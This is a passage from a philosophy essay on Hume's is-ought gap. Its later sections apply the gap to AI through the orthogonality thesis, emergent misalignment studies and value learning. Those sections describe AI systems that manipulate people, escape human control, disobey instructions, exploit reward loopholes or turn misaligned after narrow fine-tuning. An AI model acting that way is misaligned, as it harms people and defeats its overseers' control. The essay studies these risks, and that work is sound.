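Foot thinks injustice is a defect of this kind. People need to be able to rely on one another's promises, because they can't get everything they need from one another by force. In one of her examples, an anthropologist had promised a servant never to photograph him, and he kept the promise even when the man was asleep and would never have found out. On Foot's view, someone who broke his word whenever it was safe would be like the free-riding wolf. Her view denies ontological autonomy, because it makes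 goodness in a person a fact about a living thing. It also denies semantic autonomy, if understanding what a creature is already gives you the standard for judging it.

John McDowell raised a difficulty for the view that a species' way of life sets the standard for its members. He imagined a wolf that acquires reason and asks why he should hunt when he could eat what the others catch. Telling him that wolves hunt in packs doesn't answer him, because he wants to know whether to go on living as wolves do. A person can ask the same about justice. The norm of a species might also be cruel. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which helps them to breed, so by this standard a gentle lion might be the defective one. In 1958 Anscombe warned that looking for norms in the laws of nature might lead someone to "eat the weaker".

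Foot answers the second problem by saying that human good involves more than survival and reproduction, so a couple who choose to have no children, for example, need not be making a defective choice. Thompson addresses both problems. He argues that practical reason varies between species, as eyesight does. One intelligent species might reason only about how to get what it happened to want, while another might also treat "I promised" as a reason in its own right. There is no standard of good reasoning above all species, so a person who asks why she should care about justice can only be asking as a human being. In human beings, Thompson holds, sound reasoning gives weight to justice. We know this "from inside", because we reason that way ourselves, rather than from studying the species closely.

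This answers the objection about cruelty, since no survey of human aggression could show that cruelty is sound reasoning. But it makes the theory much less useful for getting from facts to oughts. You won't accept that human beings reason soundly when they give weight to justice unless you already think justice gives people reasons. Thompson admits that, at a certain level, our confidence in this must be "groundless". He also allows that a different intelligent species might have no reason to care about justice, so the ought he defends applies only to creatures like us.

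### Goodness as a natural property

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good" in natural terms. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant was good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But it is a real question, and it remains one if you replace "pleasant" with any other natural property. Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), the rejection of naturalism that followed shaped moral theory for nearly a century.

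This conclusion goes further than the argument allows, because "Is water H₂O?" was once an open question too. In the 1980s a group of philosophers, including Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, began to argue that inquiry might show what goodness is, as it did with water. They became known as Cornell realists, after the university where Boyd and Sturgeon taught. They reject ontological autonomy but can agree with Moore that "good" has no definition in natural terms.

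Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) compares goodness to the many scientific kinds that are clusters of properties, with no neat formula like H₂O. The properties in a cluster tend to occur together because some of them favour the others or because an underlying process maintains them all. Only research can show which properties belong to the cluster. Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, along with whatever helps to sustain them, such as mutual respect. Sturgeon adds that we use moral properties to explain events, as when we say that Hitler acted as he did because he was depraved.

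Other naturalists try to identify goodness with a property that can be described in non-moral terms. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton suggests that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want you to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Railton then treats moral rightness, roughly, as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally.

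In 1998 Frank Jackson proposed an account of what moral words mean. People share many beliefs about right and wrong, such as that pain is usually bad and that we should usually keep our promises. Jackson thinks a moral word refers to whatever natural property best fits its place in this network of beliefs, once people have refined those beliefs through argument. He therefore denies semantic autonomy as well as ontological autonomy. He can also answer Moore, because a definition this long and complicated would not be obvious even to someone who fully understood the word.

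None of these theories refutes Hume's law, because they all connect facts with morals by something other than logic. To get from "this policy satisfies important human needs" to "this policy is good", you need a premise about what goodness is. A naturalist thinks this premise states a natural fact, but it contains the word "good", so for the purposes of Hume's law it is a moral premise. Logically, Jackson's definition is also an extra premise.

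Naturalism also does not guarantee that people have reason to do what they ought to do. Railton accepts that an act can be morally required of someone whose aims give him no reason to do it.

### Moral Twin Earth

If goodness is like water, the word "good" should presumably work like the word "water". In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, which people there call "water". He thought their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, because what such a word refers to depends on what its users have been in contact with. If one of us and one of them argued over whether a glass of XYZ was "water", they wouldn't really be disagreeing, because each would mean a different chemical.

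Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this story against Boyd in several papers, including *Troubles on Moral Twin Earth* (1992). Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* gives a clear version. Suppose that people on Earth call an action "good" when it maximises happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth call it "good" when they could will everyone to act on the same principle. Both peoples use the word to judge actions and decide what to do. An Earthling says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it would not. If "good" worked like "water", they would be talking about different properties and would not really disagree, but they clearly seem to.

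Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked a condition in Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if people's use of the word tends, over time, to bring their beliefs closer to the truth about that property. If further thought about what is good would eventually lead both peoples to agree, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and Boyd can say that their disagreement is real. If they would never agree, even without bias or bad luck, they must differ in some further way. Perhaps one of them started with beliefs too far from the truth, reasons about goodness unreliably, or uses the word for a different purpose. Väyrynen thinks it's then no longer clear that "good" refers to the same thing for both.

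The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second is less so. If two peoples both used "good" to decide whether to kill an innocent person, they would seem to disagree however long they argued. Boyd's theory therefore looks safest if careful moral inquiry tends to converge, but nobody knows whether it does.

### Cruelty and simplicity

Putnam later argued that the division between facts and values is a mistake. His main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) is the word "cruel". If you call your child's teacher very cruel, you have criticised him and don't need to add that cruelty is bad. But a historian can also write that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion, which looks like an ordinary causal explanation. Philosophers call words like "cruel" and "brave" thick, in contrast to thin words like "good" and "ought", which describe very little. Semantic autonomy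 assumes that we can separate moral statements from non-moral ones, and Putnam thinks thick words make this impossible.

Hare tried to keep fact and value apart by splitting thick words into a description and an attitude. "Cruel" might describe an act as causing deep suffering and also express disapproval of it. Someone who did not disapprove could then use a neutral word for exactly the same acts. Putnam replies that no neutral description picks out the right acts. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not necessarily cruel. Deliberately leading a gifted young person to waste her talent may be cruel even if she never feels pain. To know which acts are cruel, you have to understand what people object to in cruelty.

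Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) suggested that a thick word might mean only that an act has some features of a certain general kind, and that those features make it good or bad. This analysis would explain why nobody can list the features without making value judgments, while still separating description from evaluation.

Even if Putnam is right that "cruel" cannot be split, Hume's law can still hold if we count "cruel" as a moral word. Jackson proposed treating every doubtful word this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The inference from "he was cruel" to "he did something bad" then has a moral premise. To refute the law, Putnam would have to show that anyone who accepts the plain facts and knows what "cruel" means must call an act cruel. But people can refuse to use a thick word. When a barrister asked Oscar Wilde in 1895 whether a story was blasphemous, he replied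 that the word was not one of his. He knew what it meant but rejected the judgment that went with it, much as Godwin did with promises.

Putnam also argued that science depends on values such as simplicity and coherence. In 1922 the philosopher and mathematician A. N. Whitehead published a theory of gravity that fitted the known observations as well as Einstein's did. According to Putnam, physicists preferred Einstein's theory about fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between the two, so they had to judge which was simpler and more plausible. If he is right, nobody can find out the facts without relying on some oughts about what to believe. This undermines the common idea that values are suspect because science does not need them. His argument does not show that any ought follows from facts, and an ought about choosing theories is not a moral one.

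### The worst possible misery for everyone

Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and author, drew a much bolder conclusion from the comparison with science. In *The Moral Landscape: How Science Can Determine Human Values* (2010), he asks readers to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it possibly can. If the word "bad" means anything, he argues, this is bad, and any other state of the universe is better. How to move away from it depends on how minds and the rest of nature work, which science can study. He concludes that moral questions have right and wrong answers, at least in principle. Harris pictures the possibilities as a landscape in which peaks represent well-being and valleys represent suffering, and he says there may be many peaks.

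The usual criticism is that science did not supply the value premise. Carroll (2011), in a blog post about the book, also titled *The Moral Landscape*, objects that science describes what happens while morality judges what should happen. The philosopher Russell Blackford complained in a review that Harris had built an "ought" into the foundations of his system. Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, answered that every science does the same. He argued that nobody considers medicine unscientific for assuming that health is worth having, or scientists unscientific for assuming that they should respect evidence and logic.

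In August 2013 Harris invited the public to prove him wrong in under 1,000 words. In *The Moral Landscape Challenge*, Harris (2013) offered $2,000 for the best essay and $20,000 for any essay that changed his mind. Blackford judged well over 400 entries and chose one by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University. Harris (2014) published it in a second post, also titled *The Moral Landscape Challenge*.

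Born argued that the comparison with science fails. Respect for evidence helps scientists choose between theories without settling in advance which one is right. Harris settles in advance which moral theory is right by assuming that well-being is the only thing valuable in itself and that we ought to maximise it. Medicine is hard to imagine without the aim of health, but people do study morality without assuming that well-being is all that matters.

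Blackford raised a further problem in a report on the entries. Everyone might agree that universal agony is very bad and still disagree about how to rank all the other possibilities, such as whether it is better to make one person miserable so that many others are slightly happier.

The essay did not change Harris's mind, so he did not owe the larger prize. In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) replied that other moral theories implicitly rely on well-being. He wrote that no sane person would call honesty a virtue if it caused only pain and chaos. That may be true, but it shows only that well-being matters, not that nothing else does. His comparison with science is consistent with Hume's law, because in making it he grants that the value premise has to be there from the start.

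In the same reply, Harris claims that "you shouldn't lie" means the same as a description of the harm that lying does to people's lives, reputations and trust in one another. This claim would contradict semantic autonomy, but Moore's question applies here too. A woman hiding a refugee can agree that lying does all this harm and still ask whether she should lie to the police at her door. If Harris is right about the meaning, "you shouldn't lie" only describes effects of lying that she already knows about, and she still has to decide what to do. Harris seems content with this, since he says there need be no imperative to be good.

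## Does the gap show that an AI's capability leaves its values open?

Harris granted that science does not supply its own first value premise. Some writers on AI safety apply a similar thought to machines. They argue that if facts about the world never imply an ought, a machine could know far more than any human and still pursue a goal that people find pointless or horrible.

### The stamp collector

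The best-known version of this argument comes from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He had described an imaginary machine with superhuman intelligence whose only goal is to collect stamps, and which eventually turns the whole world into stamps. Some viewers objected that such a machine would be stupid. Others said that a really intelligent machine would reason about morality better than we do and so would behave well. Miles answered them in *Intelligence and Stupidity: The Orthogonality Thesis*.

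He begins with "It's snowing, so you ought to put on a coat." Like the advice about the sleeping baby, this depends on an unstated ought, such as "I ought to stay alive".

Miles then defines intelligence as whatever allows an agent to choose actions that achieve its goals. To choose such actions, the agent has to answer is-questions about what the world is like and what would happen if it did one thing or another. Miles treats the agent's goals as oughts, which the agent combines with these answers to decide what to do.

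Miles also argues that final goals can't be stupid. A belief is stupid if it ignores the evidence, as when someone looks at a snowman and concludes that the day is warm. But an action is stupid only relative to a goal. Going out in the cold without a coat is sensible if you have just left a sauna and want to cool down. Instrumental goals are also judged by what they are for. Looking for a pogo stick is a bad way to reach a distant town but might be a good way to have fun. A final goal has no further goal to be judged against. Collecting stamps seems stupid to us only because it would be a poor means to the things we want. The machine is good at working out how many stamps each of its possible actions would produce, and Miles sees no reason why getting better at this would ever change its goal from collecting stamps to feeding the hungry.

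### Bostrom's thesis

Miles is defending the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

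Bostrom appeals to the Humean theory of motivation, not to Hume's law. If beliefs never move anyone without a desire, an agent can learn any number of truths without coming to want anything new. But he thinks his thesis could be true even if this theory is false, for any of three reasons. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. An agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might build a system with nothing like human beliefs and desires, and still direct it at any goal they liked.

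Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning, which is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

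Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal you chose. He expects that a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex to be workable. He points out that anyone who denies it must claim there is some goal that no highly capable agent could have, so that even a society with huge resources and a million years to build such an agent would be bound to fail. That seems hard to believe of a goal involving stamps. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

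### What Hume's law adds

Miles's conclusion does not follow from Hume's law, even though he treats goals as oughts. "The machine wants stamps" is an is-statement about the machine, just as "Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik" is an is-statement about Fischer. The machine wants stamps because of how people built or trained it, which is an ordinary case of one fact explaining another.

Suppose that, by some law of psychology, every mind above a certain level of intelligence became kind. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, but nobody would have deduced an ought from an is, so Hume's law could still be true. Now suppose Hume's law is false and the stamp collector finds a flawless proof, from physics alone, that it ought not to kill anyone. It might accept the proof and keep killing, like the woman who understands a proof that she ought to give to charity and gives nothing.

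The thesis therefore needs a premise about motivation, namely that an agent can keep learning, even about morality, without changing its final goals. Miles provides one when he says that understanding human morality is different from wanting to act on it, and that the stamp collector could understand our ethics perfectly and use that understanding only to manipulate us. This premise is the main support for the thesis, and it doesn't depend on Hume's law. Miles's claim that final goals can't be stupid also depends more on his definition of intelligence than on Hume's law, since Parfit could accept the law and still call some final goals irrational.

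Hume's law does show that the stamp collector can accept every fact about human suffering and still deny, without contradicting itself, that it ought to prevent any. We therefore can't expect a machine to discover that its goals are bad simply by checking its reasoning for logical mistakes. Anyone who thinks intelligence will make a machine good has to explain what else would change its goals.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

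One answer is that an intelligent machine would think about its goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the argument that AI could wipe out humanity because superintelligent AI would escape human control and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They think both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escaped our control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, and humans can reflect on and revise their goals. Only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, can be combined with any goal. Existing game-playing programs have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board.

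Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine needs some standard to judge its goals by. Suppose a machine built to maximise paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal is still paperclips at that point, so it will judge both options by how many paperclips they would lead to, and it will nearly always keep its current goal. One exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine switched to preserving ecosystems, and promised it many more paperclips if it did. The machine would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

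Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes the same point by separating ability from motive. A superintelligent machine could write the best ethics papers and be able to reconsider its goals, yet have no reason of its own to change them.

But people do sometimes change their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive for food, which we don't revise. That isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. Häggström has a better explanation, which is that people change their goals partly because they have never been clear about what those goals are. A machine that emerged from training with half-formed goals might be in the same position, and his argument about paperclips wouldn't apply to it. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that a generally intelligent machine might revise its goals.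 But to show that it would be safe, they would also need to show that reflection would lead to decent goals from most starting points.

### Would a superintelligence discover moral truths?

Some moral realists think a machine far more intelligent than any human would discover truths of mathematics and logic that have escaped us, and they see no reason why it would miss the moral ones. It would realise that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals. These realists are not persuaded by the fact that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, because we can also imagine someone who reasons brilliantly about everything else but rejects evolution, and we don't expect a superintelligence to be like that.

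The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. A machine that rejected evolution would make worse predictions about bacteria and fossils, so it would have a reason to correct itself whatever its goals were. A machine would have no such reason to start caring about happiness, because it could predict everything equally well without caring.

Häggström says the realist needs objective moral truths to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn them, and knowledge of them to make the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and accepts that, if true, it would defeat his argument about paperclips. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

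The last requirement is a strong form of a view called moral internalism, which says that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% internalism. He argues that even if both views are true, they don't make a superintelligence safe. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never be moved by it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, and say only that they don't sincerely judge that they ought to act. In the same way, a machine might state that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism implies that the statement wasn't a sincere moral judgment, but doesn't rule out the killing.

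Dung's reply works against internalism when internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A realist could make the stronger claim that understanding a moral truth causes a mind to care about it. That claim is about how minds work, so a definition of moral judgment can't establish it.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more cautious than many realists. She compares moral truths to mathematical theorems, which humans and machines could both prove, and thinks that if such truths exist there is "a decent chance" that people and AI will come to share values. She doesn't call this certain, because there is no agreed way to discover moral truths and because an agent can recognise an obligation and still break it. She also notes that a machine that had found the true morality would be obliged to disobey any of our instructions that conflicted with it. Häggström mentions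 a more alarming possibility, which Bostrom raised in 2014. If pleasure is all that matters, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

### What training tends to produce

A mind can be possible but unlikely to result from the methods people use to build AI. Dung thinks reinforcement learning supports the orthogonality thesis in practice too. Developers choose a reward function, which gives the system points for what it does, and training makes the system better at earning them. They can train a system to pursue silly rewards skilfully. Some game-playing systems, for example, have gone round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether every reward function could be used to train the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

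Language models seem to be a harder case for the thesis. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis does not apply to them because they learn values along with knowledge. They learn to continue text that people wrote, and people mostly write things that their readers find morally acceptable. A language model asked to design the most efficient paperclip factory wouldn't propose human flesh as raw material, because that would be a very implausible continuation. Heylighen adds that a machine pursuing a single goal would have to evaluate an impossible number of actions. Language models avoid this by considering only plausible next steps, and he thinks their values help to select them.

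This is a reasonable explanation of why language models usually give decent answers. But people also write propaganda, crime novels and fraudulent emails, so a model that has learned to predict human writing has also learned how cruel and dishonest people talk. Further training can bring this out. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) cites Betley and colleagues, who showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. The paper reproduces this by training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Both versions of the model had learned from the same original text, so the knowledge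 they took from it can't explain why one behaved much worse.

Later work has found the effect in many settings. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists studies in which the effect appeared after training on bad medical advice, and others in which it appeared after models learned to earn rewards by exploiting loopholes, including in a company's real training runs. It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models become bad in general because that is easier to learn than being bad at one thing only. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varied across questions. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong by examining the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.

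These results count against Heylighen's claim that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, since a model with the same knowledge can behave much worse. They also suggest that training is constrained in which goals it can produce. A model's values seem to come in groups, and what it learned earlier affects which group it acquires.

There is also evidence that more capable models have more similar values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders, and used the answers to estimate how much it valued each outcome. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, with A preferred to B, B to C and C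 to A. Preferences were more alike among models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models' values converge because developers train them on much of the same text. A moral realist might hope that the models were converging on the truth, but the values the researchers found were not reassuring. The preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even on new questions. Models trained in similar ways may well end up with similar values, but their developers can still change those values. The study measured stated choices between short descriptions, so it is weaker evidence of what the models would do when acting on their own.

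### Learning values from choices

If a machine's capability doesn't give it good values, developers might have it learn them by observing people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't infer what people want from their behavior alone.

Suppose Maya can have tea or coffee every morning and always has tea. At least three explanations fit her behaviour equally well. The obvious one is that she values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and picks whichever she values more. But she might value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and pick whichever she values less, or she might not care about either and drink tea automatically. A machine that used the second explanation to help Maya would bring her coffee.

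A person's behaviour can be written as *p*(*R*), where the reward function *R* represents what she wants and the planner *p* turns her wants into actions. The opposite planner, −*p*, treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Watching Maya for longer or in other situations doesn't show which pair is right, and neither does asking her, because what she says is also behaviour. In fact, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

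When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it needs only two extra minus signs. The explanation in which Maya wants nothing is probably simpler still, because a realistic account of a person has to include all their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation, and suggest drawing on the fact that people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

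The paper describes its result as an instance of the is-ought problem, which is only partly right. "Maya wants tea" is an is-statement, so the tea example shows that one kind of fact doesn't settle another. Hume's gap appears when we decide which of her wants should count. If Maya smokes every day and keeps trying to stop, someone has to decide whether to help her smoke or help her quit.

Spizzirri (2026) focuses on this second difficulty in *The Specification Trap*. Many developers train language models on people's choices between two answers. Someone might choose an answer out of moral conviction, on a whim, to fit in, or because she misread the question, and the record of her choice would look the same. A machine could learn more about what people choose from more records, but not which choices were right. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Full-Stack Alignment* that economists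 try to clean up such data by leaving out, for example, choices driven by addiction. But deciding what to leave out already takes a judgment about what is good for people.

A designer can reply that she doesn't need to derive values from data. She can openly assume a moral premise, for example that a machine should help people get what they would want if calm and well informed, and then use data to find out what they would want. Spizzirri objects that this only moves the gap. For instance, a designer who assumes that a person's values fit a single scale of utility makes a moral commitment that looks like a technical choice. He thinks this assumption is false because values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

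He may be right, but his objection applies to one premise, not to assuming a premise at all. If Hume's law is true, any argument about what a machine should do needs a moral premise. A designer who states her premise lets other people criticise it and propose a better one. Spizzirri would rather have machines keep revising their values as they interact with people, but he too would need a premise about which revisions are improvements.
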